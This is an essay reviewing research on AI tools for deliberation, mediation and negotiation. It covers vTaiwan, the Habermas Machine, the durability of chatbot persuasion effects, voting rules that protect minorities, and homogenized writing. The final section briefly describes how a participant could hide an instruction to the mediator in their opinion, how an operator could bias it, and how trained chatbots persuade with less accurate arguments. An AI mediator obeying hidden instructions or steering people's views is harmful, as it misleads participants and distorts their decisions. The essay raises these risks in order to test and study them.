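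Ramos gives AI little credit for the agreement itself in the transcript of Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). When Britain and Russia turned out to hold the same position, she phoned the British to ask whether they were happy with that. She would have liked an AI to track each country's usual position, but she had staff who prepared briefings instead.

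Ramos was speaking at the launch of MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center to build such tools. Charlie Posniak, one of its researchers, said building them is difficult because countries can change the rules during a negotiation and may lie about what they want, and because success is hard to define when so many parties have different goals. The project held a demonstration in April 2026. Its page, now titled *Computational Statecraft*, describes its aims and the tools it is developing but reports no results from a real negotiation.

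In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI from a start-up called ComplexChaos in Bonn to work out their priorities and look for shared ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that this cut coordination time by 60% and raised empathy by 35%. The people who run ComplexChaos wrote the article, and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The article gives no baseline for the 60% and doesn't report whether the negotiators agreed on anything they wouldn't have agreed on otherwise.

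Sway, a tool for universities and other educational institutions, pairs students who disagree for a private text conversation, in which an AI facilitator helps them examine their reasoning. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 100 institutions have used it, for almost 14,000 conversations. Sway's founder, Simon Cullen, says that close to half of participants are surprised by the quality of the other side's arguments. He judges Sway by whether students understand each other's reasoning, so this figure doesn't measure agreement. It also doesn't show how many students would have been surprised if they had talked without the AI.

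### Why do success stories prove so little?

People who join these processes probably differ from those who stay away. One of the Uber comments said the government should simply shut the company down and that citizens had no need to give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other comment, but people who agreed with it had little reason to join the consultation. AI may also put some people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

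In some countries, people may also be afraid to answer honestly. In the 2026 Libyan survey, 67% named fear of arrest or retaliation as the main reason people can't express political views online. A participant in a UN workshop, quoted by UNSMIL, called digital platforms too "unsafe" for an inclusive political process in Libya.

Organisers influence the result through the question they ask. vTaiwan asked whether Uber's service needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies and car rental firms. Moats and Tseng point out that people could answer this yes or no, which made two opposing camps more likely. Asking how to regulate Uber might have revealed more positions and made the story of two camps coming together less dramatic.

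Failures are also less likely to become public. Konya and colleagues published only a selection of their results, because someone could use the rest to stir up division. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't see which statements divided the participants. And people who have heard a success story may not hear about later setbacks. When Finland launched its own Polis campaign in 2023, it cited the Uber case as inspiration, according to Democracy Technologies. By then, Taiwan had ended the rental-car truce and moved Uber into its taxi programme.

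Better evidence is possible without experimenting on a peace process. A government with 40 stalled regulations could send 20 of them, chosen at random, to an online consultation and handle the others as usual. Two years later, it could count how many in each group had become law and how many were still in dispute. Organisers of a peace dialogue could at least ask participants to vote on the same draft statements before and after it, and publish the share that failed.

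### Who can turn an agreement into a decision?

People who run these processes often say the hardest part comes after the agreement. Hsu called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that consultations without consequences could become "openwashing", a false appearance of transparency.

Tang thought vTaiwan's legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders taking part and agreeing on a working group, so that nobody in parliament or the media could deny there was a consensus. Tang said this process didn't work for Uber. A foreign company with its own lawyers and investors doesn't fit easily into a system that relies on everyone taking part voluntarily.

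In a peace process, the people who reach an agreement may have no power to carry it out. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could demand a ceasefire, but only the warring parties could stop fighting. Libya's latest UN-led dialogue, which ended in June 2026, brought together about 120 people from across the country. The dialogue's recommendations are non-binding, according to New Kerala (2026). UNSMIL reports that three members told a public meeting that neither they nor the UN mission could implement them.

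People also need to trust how an agreement came about. ICDI (2023), an outside report on the UN's political work in Libya, found that participants had no access to the agenda, minutes or results of the political dialogue, and that many Libyans doubted the UN's neutrality. The organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian project tried to avoid such doubts by having representatives of both sides review the questions, draft statements and results.

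Taiwan has partly solved the problem of authority through Join, a government-run petition platform that nearly five million people had used by 2018. When a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part replies point by point. The agency can still say no, but it has to explain why. In one case, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. The ideas that won broad support focused on prevention instead, and by August 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks for cars.

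## Do the gains last?

The truce between Uber and Taiwan's government lasted about two years, but few experiments have tested whether an agreement holds even a week later. The Habermas Machine's gain of about eight points and the convergence Li and colleagues measured are both based on the positions participants gave at the end of the session. The experiments with live facilitators and negotiation tools also ended with the task.

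Two studies of AI-assisted conversations between people followed up with their participants. In the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, the writing assistant had no detectable benefit after nearly three months. In the other study, a deliberation on climate policy, the organisers surveyed participants again after a year.

None of the negotiation experiments tracked whether the parties kept their deal. In the jersey dispute, a seller could promise to take down a hostile review, but the review was fictional. Opinion surveys can't show whether a deal was kept, because people sometimes keep deals they regret and break deals they still think are fair. Tessler and colleagues warn that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other.

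### A year after an AI-moderated deliberation

The climate event, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, was a deliberative poll. Organisers of these polls survey a representative sample of the public, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. In 2021, 962 Americans took part by video in 104 small groups. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, an analysis by the researchers who ran the poll, an AI-assisted moderator kept a queue of speakers, gave each of them 45 seconds, prompted quiet members and stepped in when someone was uncivil. The moderator was therefore closer to a live facilitator than to the Habermas Machine.

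Compared with 661 people who only answered the surveys, participants changed their views significantly on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions. Republicans moved the most, and on many issues their support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Among people who had taken part in the deliberation, those who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely to want Democrats to control Congress than those who didn't. In the comparison group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. The researchers found no such difference between the groups for crime or democracy, which participants hadn't discussed, so the deliberation seems to have had an effect specific to climate that lasted a year.

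However, the one-year results concern how people connected climate to their vote, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats were still closer on policy. The deliberation may even have pushed people apart on how to vote. Participants who put climate first were about 10% more likely than the comparison group to favour Democratic control, while those who thought it unimportant were 23% less likely. The comparison group also didn't deliberate at all, so the study can't show how much the software contributed.

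### What lasted after human-led deliberation

Two years earlier, in September 2019, the same team had held a similar event with human moderators. The first America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend of discussion about the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, reported large immediate shifts in policy views. The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

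*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed these voters and a comparison group of 844 through the 2020 presidential election. Ten months after the weekend, participants' policy positions had moved a long way back towards where they started. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the comparison group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy positions.

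Other effects lasted, and one appeared only later. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the comparison group and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth hearing. They were better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, although they had not improved at this by the end of the weekend. A year after the event, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the comparison group.

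Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference in voting to a "civic awakening", meaning that deliberation made people more engaged and more likely to vote according to their policy views. The two groups had similar backgrounds and party loyalties, which makes some simpler explanations less likely. But the researchers assume that no unmeasured factor made people both more engaged and more likely to choose Biden.

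A weekend with the same dozen or so people is a much stronger intervention than 15 minutes with an AI mediator. If the weekend's effect on policy positions was gone within ten months, the Habermas Machine's eight-point gain probably would not last longer.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think it matters whether the gains last in public consultation, which aims to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is reasonable if a council will vote the following week. But people have to live with a ceasefire or a road closure for months, and in that time many may return to their old views.

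### What people keep from talking to a chatbot

Most of the follow-up evidence comes from experiments in which one person talks to a chatbot. This evidence bears only indirectly on agreement, because the chatbot has nothing to give up, the real opponents never hear about the conversation, and no group has to accept anything. The chatbot also usually plays a character or tries to change the person's mind, whereas a mediator is supposed to work from what both sides want. Still, these experiments show how quickly the effects of a short conversation with an AI can fade.

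In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes. The AI either played a typical Republican and explained Republican views on the environment, or debated whether cats or dogs are better. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to the "Republican" rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly on a 100-point scale (d = 0.46).

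Some warmth probably lasts, but very little. When 84% of participants answered again a week later, the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points (d = 0.05). The plausible range was −0.4 to 2.5 points, so at most about a quarter of the original gain was left. Many participants rated Republicans near zero, which makes averages a poor guide, so the researchers also compared participants' ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained, a statistically significant amount. In a follow-up to a separate experiment with ten-minute chats, the effect fell from d = 0.58 to 0.15 after a week.

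Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) followed up after a longer delay in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Their 1,983 participants each chose a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared the other versions with the least surprising one, in which the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's own party and agreed with them.

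Talking to an opponent who agreed had the largest effect. It reduced affective polarization, how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one, by 5.29 points on the same kind of scale. At least four weeks later, the reduction was 1.23 points. Given the standard error, the plausible range is from a 3.4-point reduction to a 1.0-point increase, so the effect may have disappeared.

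One effect clearly lasted. People who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw their party's position as further from their own, by 3.89 points (plausible range 1.95 to 5.83). This is a more realistic view of how varied a party is, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to the other side. People who had met an agreeable opponent also still saw the other party's position as closer to theirs, by 4.56 points, but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

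The effects of persuasion seem to last better than gains in warmth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), LLMs tried to persuade British adults to adopt a particular position on a political issue. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

| What changed | Follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
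|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | 1 week | 11% |
| Preference for one's own party over the other (Kim and colleagues) | 4 weeks or more | 23% |
| Perceived distance from the other party's position (Kim and colleagues) | 4 weeks or more | 40% |
| Opinion on a political issue (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Perceived distance from one's own party's position (Kim and colleagues) | 4 weeks or more | 73% |

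The table suggests that friendly feelings towards the other side fade faster than people's own opinions or their beliefs about what the other side thinks. The evidence is weak, because the experiments differed in many ways and the first three figures are very uncertain.

The experiment most directly aimed at convergence also found a lasting effect. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much the United States should help Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (no support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). A chatbot argued to half of them for the middle position, keeping support at its current level. This reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the other half, and the difference was still statistically significant after about a month.

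However, the chatbot in Walter's comparison group had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinions. If it succeeded, some of the 20 points came from views hardening in that group. The experiment also brought people together by pushing them all towards a policy the researcher had picked as the midpoint, and a mediator that did this would be steering the group.

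Costello, Pennycook and Rand had already raised hopes of lasting change in 2024 with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. But conspiracy theories are factual claims that evidence can refute, so the result may not apply to two neighbours who accept the same facts about a road closure and disagree because they want different things.

Some benefits might not appear until later. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had Americans argue with an AI in two sessions 14 days apart. People who argued for their own side became less polarised straight away than people who had to argue against their own views. But between the sessions, the second group became slightly more inclined to see things from other people's point of view (d = 0.17). This finding is tentative because the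 researchers hadn't planned the analysis and the comparison group without AI had just ten people.

### Why might a gain fade?

People may forget the reasons that changed their minds. Several of the chatbot experiments suggest that much of the persuasion comes from information. The LLMs that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were 27% more persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence than when simply told to be persuasive. In a second experiment by Walter, on immigration, reading a list of arguments worked about as well as discussing them with an AI or with a person paid for success. Participants who felt they had learned something tended to change their opinions more, while enjoying the conversation made no clear difference.

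If reasons are what matters, a mediator that explains why the other side wants something should have a longer-lasting effect than one that only finds agreeable wording. The experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues doesn't settle this. Their "Republican" chatbot differed from the cats-and-dogs one more in contradicting stereotypes than in friendliness, yet participants' warmth toward Republicans faded. But the follow-up survey didn't check whether participants remembered what they had learned about Republicans.

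Another plausible reason for the reversal is that, as Fishkin and colleagues point out, their participants returned to their own social networks and media habits in the middle of a bitter election campaign. But this doesn't fit well with one result from the two follow-ups by Lira Luttges and colleagues. The remaining warmth was greatest among the more extreme half of partisans (d = 0.26), who presumably return to the most partisan surroundings. That analysis was exploratory too.

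Relationships didn't do much to preserve opinions in Dallas, where people stayed in the same small group all weekend and their policy positions still drifted back. Relationships might do more to help people keep an agreement. A shopkeeper who has got to know the parents may put up with the school-run closure even after deciding again that it's a bad idea.

A public commitment could work in a similar way, since someone who has signed a statement in front of the neighbours would be embarrassed to back out. The Habermas Machine's procedure is private, which produces more candid opinions but loses this advantage. None of the follow-up studies tested the effect of signing in public.

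Finally, part of the gain may never have been real, because participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Guessing would have been fairly easy in the experiment with 1,104 Democrats, where some people had to say how they felt about Republicans just after hearing a "Republican" explain his party's views. It was harder in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because everyone discussed politics with a partisan chatbot and nobody could see the other versions. Kim and colleagues still accept that their immediate results could include some answers of this kind, and they treat those results as an upper limit on any lasting change.

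### A follow-up that could tell the causes apart

Researchers can hide the purpose of a follow-up survey. Walter ran his under a different account name, with a new layout and extra questions on other subjects, and 70% of participants took part without being told it was connected to the first study. Kim and colleagues also presented their second survey as unrelated. But both follow-ups took place about a month after the original study, so if the effect shrinks, researchers can't tell whether people changed back or had only been trying to please them the first time.

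A better experiment would separate the two by sending some participants a disguised survey the day after the session and others an openly connected one. It could then repeat the disguised survey after a month and again after six months. Suppose a researcher recruits groups of neighbours with real local disputes and has an AI mediator help each group write a statement. Random assignment could test each of the explanations:

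| Comparison between randomly chosen groups | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Disguised survey or openly connected survey, both the next day | Answers meant to please researchers |
| Reminder of each other's reasons or an unrelated message, before the one-month survey | Forgetting |
| Live conversation as well as the mediator, or the mediator alone | Relationships |
| Statement signed and published, or kept private | Public commitment |
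| Regular news from both sides or no extra news, during the months afterwards | Return to a partisan setting |

The study would also need groups that talk for the same length of time without an AI, and it would have to be large. If only a third of an effect remains, detecting it takes about nine times as many groups as detecting the original. Getting whole groups to return is also difficult. Kim and colleagues got 82% of participants to come back, which is a good rate, but if each member of a group of five independently has an 82% chance of returning, all five will return in only 37% of groups. At Walter's rate of 70%, that falls to 17%. The group agreement index can change just because someone is missing, so researchers would have to pay a bonus when the whole group returns, or analyse how far each person has moved instead.

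It would be easier to find out whether people keep their deals. An online marketplace could randomly offer an AI mediator in some disputes, then record whether the buyer got the refund and the reviews came down by the agreed date. It should count the deals kept per dispute, not per settlement. Suppose that 50 out of 100 disputes settle without a mediator and the parties keep 42 of those deals, while 60 out of 100 settle with the AI and the parties keep 45. The AI would have led to three more kept deals per 100 disputes, even though the share of settlements kept would be 75% instead of 84% because it had also settled some of the harder cases.

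## Do the tools flatten differences or lose minority views?

People have little reason to stand by an agreement that never reflected their views, and those views can get lost in several ways when a group uses an AI tool. Suppose a shopkeeper is the only one of five neighbours who opposes closing their road. An AI mediator might leave the objection out of the group statement. The shopkeeper might drop it during the discussion because the other four support the closure. Or an AI writing assistant might turn "my fish arrives at two on Thursdays" into "local business needs", so the group learns of the objection but very little about the reason for it.

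These problems need different solutions, because a better voting rule could keep the objection in the statement but can't help a shopkeeper who has already given in.

### Does the Habermas Machine's voting rule favour majorities?

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Habermas Machine does lose minority views. On average, minorities influenced its statements at least in proportion to their size, but that doesn't guarantee the minority in any particular group the same influence. Under the Schulze method, a draft can win through a series of slim majorities even if everyone outside those majorities hates it.

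Suppose the five neighbours rank three drafts as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours | All-day closure | School-run closure | Speed bumps |
| Two neighbours | School-run closure | Speed bumps | All-day closure |

The all-day closure wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, although two of the five people like it least. The school-run closure is everyone's first or second choice, so it looks like the better answer if the aim is common ground.

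Chooi and colleagues propose choosing from what the economist Hervé Moulin called the proportional veto core, which gives every possible group of voters a veto that grows with its size. A group can block a draft if the share of drafts that all its members prefer to it is larger than the share of people outside the group. In the example:

- **All-day closure:** the two opponents both prefer two of the three drafts (67%), and 60% of the neighbours are outside their group. They can block it.
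- **School-run closure:** the three who want more prefer one draft of the three (33%), and 40% are outside their group. They can't block it.
- **Speed bumps:** all five prefer the school-run closure (33%), and nobody is outside the group. They can block it.

Only the school-run closure remains. With many drafts and a large population, a simple procedure finds a statement that comes close to meeting this standard. The software picks a person at random, asks which of the remaining drafts they like least, deletes that draft, and repeats until one is left. The number of drafts it needs depends on how strict the guarantee should be, not on the number of people.

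### How much difference would the veto make?

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated voters. For each of six political topics, an LLM played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule then picked a winner based on only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements.

They scored each winner by how far the group with the strongest case exceeded the threshold for a veto. A score of 0 means that no group could block the statement. The all-day closure would score 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. These were the average scores on one of the most divisive topics and one of the least affected by the choice of rule:

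| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count (more points for higher ranks) | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

The Schulze method's scores were worse than the veto rule's, as the theory predicts, but still low. Even on abortion, its average winner was much less objectionable by this measure than the all-day closure in the example. Chooi and colleagues suggest the Borda count as a practical compromise because it is easy to calculate and explain. In the example, the Borda count would also have picked the school-run closure, by seven points to six.

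One weakness of the veto is that it depends on the mix of drafts. Suppose the LLM had written three versions of the all-day closure, making five drafts in total, and everyone ranked those three versions in the same order. The two opponents would prefer only two of the five drafts (40%) to the best version, which is no longer enough to block it. The three supporters would prefer three of the five (60%) to the school-run closure, so they could now block that, and the majority would get its way.

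Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must broadly consider the mix fair. One approach they suggest is writing drafts from the viewpoints of randomly chosen voters. But if three out of five people want an all-day closure, most of the drafts may well propose one. The veto protects a minority best when the drafts include plenty of options that the minority would accept.

The tests also suggest that voting matters more when a group is unlike the general public. Chooi and colleagues asked an LLM to write a common-ground statement directly, without a vote. With a broad mix of simulated voters, its statements on abortion scored about as well as the Schulze winners. When all the voters were conservative, the LLM did worse than a randomly chosen statement. It scored 0.28 when given only the topic and 0.23 when given 20 of the voters' statements, compared with 0.18 for the random statement and 0.001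 for the veto rule's choice (lower is better). A church group or a farmers' union could therefore get a compromise that suits the average citizen better than its own members.

An LLM played every voter in these main tests, so the tests show how the rules behave but not how real people would react. People might find a statement that survives every veto too bland to be worth signing. Researchers could test this by running the Habermas Machine with both rules and asking each group's least satisfied member to rate the results.

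### Whose opinions go missing from summaries?

A voting rule can only choose among the drafts it gets, and an LLM may leave some opinions out of all of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested LLM summaries and scored their coverage of people's opinions from 0 to 1. The gap in coverage between self-described minorities and everyone else was up to 0.08 for opinions on tariffs and about 0.02 for opinions on how AI changes people's lives. These gaps are modest, and the scores come from a model that was trained to imitate human ratings but matched them only moderately well. However, when the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of similar sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

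They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as an argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The summaries covered these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04. Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority were in both. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, often in hesitant language, and many with a rare argument didn't know it was rare.

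An organiser who asks "who feels left out?" will therefore miss many of the people whose arguments a summary is likely to omit. Showing participants the draft before it becomes final, as the Habermas Machine does, would help, because even someone who feels part of the majority can notice that their point is missing.

### Can AI protect a lone dissenter?

Including minority views in a text doesn't help people who are too afraid to express theirs. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with 96 Koreans in 24 online groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to prove themselves with a bold decision. They also told the junior that the seniors would decide whether the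 junior got a bonus, but in the end they paid everyone the same.

Each group had 20 minutes to choose a new team leader and another 20 to choose a contractor. It made one decision without AI and the other with one of two GPT-4o tools. One tool posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. The other did the same, but also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature, so the seniors couldn't tell whether any of the AI's objections came from a person.

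*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that decisions followed the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. Lee and Lee conclude that neither tool was enough to change what groups decided. But each tool was used in only 12 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The seniors also had a three-to-one majority, so groups could have followed their preference without silencing anyone.

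The juniors' own ratings are more revealing:

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The tool meant to protect juniors made them feel less safe and less satisfied than having no AI. In interviews, seniors explained that they hadn't taken the AI's messages seriously. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior who had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion felt intimidated when it didn't. Players in the bargaining game studied by Godazgar and colleagues also did worse when others believed they were AI.

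Other parts of the design may have contributed. Juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared, and by then the conversation might have moved on. They also had to decide what to tell the AI while following the discussion. One complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

When the AI only made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The AI's disagreement with the majority seems to make dissenters feel less alone, and they lose nothing if the others ignore it. However, a junior who is happier with the process but still has no influence on the decision may just have become easier to overrule.

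Only 12 juniors used each tool, so these results need repeating, ideally in a workplace with a real hierarchy. They also may not apply to the Habermas Machine. It, too, puts people's private opinions into its own words, but everyone has to read and vote on the text, so a majority can't ignore it as easily as a message in a chat.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

A tool can also broaden a discussion without speaking for anyone in it. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with this list, and the bot posted a missing argument in a message that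 began "Have you considered".

In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, while groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot. It worked best when labelled a "moderator". When it appeared to be an ordinary participant, it clearly affected how many arguments individuals raised in the first experiment but not in the second.

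Telling people that the bot was an AI made no detectable difference. The Korean seniors, by contrast, said they had dismissed messages because they came from an AI. These participants may have found it easier to take up a new idea because they only had to talk, while the seniors had a decision to make and a position to defend.

Groups gained only one or two arguments per discussion, although the bot itself contributed up to three. The count also includes arguments people took up in reply to the bot, so it doesn't show that anyone revealed a view they had been holding back. Participation didn't become more balanced. With most versions of the bot in the second experiment, people rated the discussion as less representative of different viewpoints, by up to 0.19 of the typical spread of scores, and felt they had less opportunity to take part.

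So the bot gave people more to think about but didn't make them feel better represented. Its arguments came from a list supplied by experts, not from the quiet members of the group, so it will never mention the shopkeeper's fish delivery if that isn't on the list.

A group can also lose a view because the person who holds it leaves. In the experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, participants discussed an issue over several rounds and could change groups between rounds. They changed their position in only 6.4% of cases, but on average about a third of them left their group after each round. The mix of opinions within groups therefore changed mainly because people moved. On a platform where people can come and go, agreement may rise only because dissenters have left.

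### Does AI make people's writing more alike?

Even people who keep their views may start to express them the same way as everyone else. There is good evidence that AI writing tools can cause this loss of variety, which is called homogenization.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Texts by Indians and Americans on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44).

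The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the other way round. The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but their descriptions became vaguer. One person writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who used AI wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

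This kind of loss could matter a great deal to a mediator. An AI mediator can do much less with "We need to respect local traditions" than with an explanation of which street a procession uses and on what date. Such details often make a compromise possible because they show what a person needs and what they could give up.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this gap to estimate the tool's effects from a collection of 1.5 million petitions. Access to the tool made petitions 23% more similar to one another and about 50% longer. Independent raters thought these petitions were better written, but the petitions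 were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

Studies disagree on whether AI makes people's writing more alike. Padmakumar and He found that writing with an LLM made argumentative essays by different people more similar, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which access to AI did not make students' essays more similar. Those essays were already very close to the assigned reading material (a similarity score of 0.814), which may have left little room for AI to make them more alike.

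### Has anyone measured this in deliberation?

The evidence is limited and mixed. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 221 people joined nine online discussions, some of which included AI agents. The average similarity between posts by humans was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it, so people's contributions were more varied with AI. The result is promising, but nine discussions are too few to be confident in it, because people in the same discussion influence each other.

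Habermolt's AI representatives, by contrast, tended to write similar opinions when they hadn't interviewed their users on the topic. The two results are compatible because the AI was used differently. In the nine discussions, the agents gave people something to respond to, and people still wrote their own posts. Habermolt's representatives wrote the opinions for their users, much as the Change.org tool often wrote petitions.

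If that explanation is right, AI is more likely to reduce variety when it writes for people than when it talks with them. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a mediator's users a writing assistant for their opening opinions. They could then check whether those opinions are more alike than the other half's, and whether the resulting group statement leaves out details that the other half's statement includes.

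### Reporting the disagreement instead

Some designers try to avoid losing minority views by making disagreement part of the result. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which LLM agents play the people a policy would affect, each with a particular background and set of values. The agents propose policies and object to each other's proposals. An objection must quote the argument it challenges, and if nobody answers the objection, the agent that made the argument must concede. The final report explains each position and assesses the proposals by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the agents can't agree, the report presents their disagreement as a finding and gives the reasons for it.

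*EJAI* (2026) describes a similar approach to disputes about data centres. Two AI characters argue from the same evidence, and the system presents their exchange in a table. Its builders also test whether the two positions stay distinct.

These designs suit officials who want to understand a conflict before they decide, but the participants in the debates are simulated. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating KITA AI's results as a consultation with the population and report no trial with human groups. They add that the system can't recover a voice missing from the initial list of characters, which an LLM may have drawn up. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), LLM agents start from much more similar views than randomly selected people do. A debate among them may therefore understate how deeply people disagree, even if it ends without a consensus.

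With real participants, an AI mediator could let members who reject the group statement write a short dissent in their own words, as judges can when they disagree with a ruling. The dissent would appear below the statement, with the number of people who endorsed each text. The shopkeeper's point about the fish delivery would then stay on the record even if the other four neighbours voted to close the road. Researchers could add dissents to a random half of statements, then check whether the dissenters feel better represented and whether the majority still endorses its own text after reading them.

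## Can the tool, its operator or a participant steer the result?

Minority views can disappear without anyone intending it, but people can also use an AI mediator to change a group's decision on purpose. If the council runs the mediator for the five neighbours and already wants to close their road, it could instruct the mediator to favour closure. One of the parents could exaggerate their demands, or hide an instruction to the mediator in their written opinion. The mediator might also favour one side because of its training, even if everyone uses it honestly.

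### Fair wording or persuasive wording?

The Habermas Machine was trained on people's approval of group statements. This training rewards statements that win approval by representing everyone well, but also those that win it by making one side's case sound stronger than it is.

Training can make a model more persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* summarises the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved almost 77,000 people. Chatbots were more persuasive after post-training, which refines a finished model towards a particular goal. The fact-filled arguments that worked best also tended to be less accurate. Unlike the Habermas Machine, these models were meant to persuade, so the experiments show only that there is a real risk of AI tools steering people's views.

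Researchers could separate fair wording from persuasive wording by comparing who endorses a statement. Fair wording should appeal most to the people whose views it represents, while persuasive wording should work on almost anyone. In Bakker and colleagues' test with the 2022 prototype, members whose opinions the model never saw were more likely to disagree with its statement, which is reassuring. Researchers could also reduce a statement to a plain list of its proposals and reasons. If fewer people endorsed the list, the original wording probably accounted for some of the support, although people may also just prefer readable prose.

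A third test would check whether the mediator favours one side. The mediator would first get opinions from three supporters and two opponents of the closure, then from three opponents and two supporters with equally good arguments. A neutral mediator should lean as far towards the opponents the second time as it did towards the supporters the first time.

### Why "no significant bias" isn't enough

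In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found no significant evidence that their AI mediator had biased people's opinions, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a bias. Most studies of this size would have the same problem. If a mediator moved people three points towards one side on a 100-point scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with 100 people using that mediator and 100 using a neutral one would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the bias. An 80% chance would require about 1,100 people per mediator, and more if they deliberated in groups, because members influence each other.

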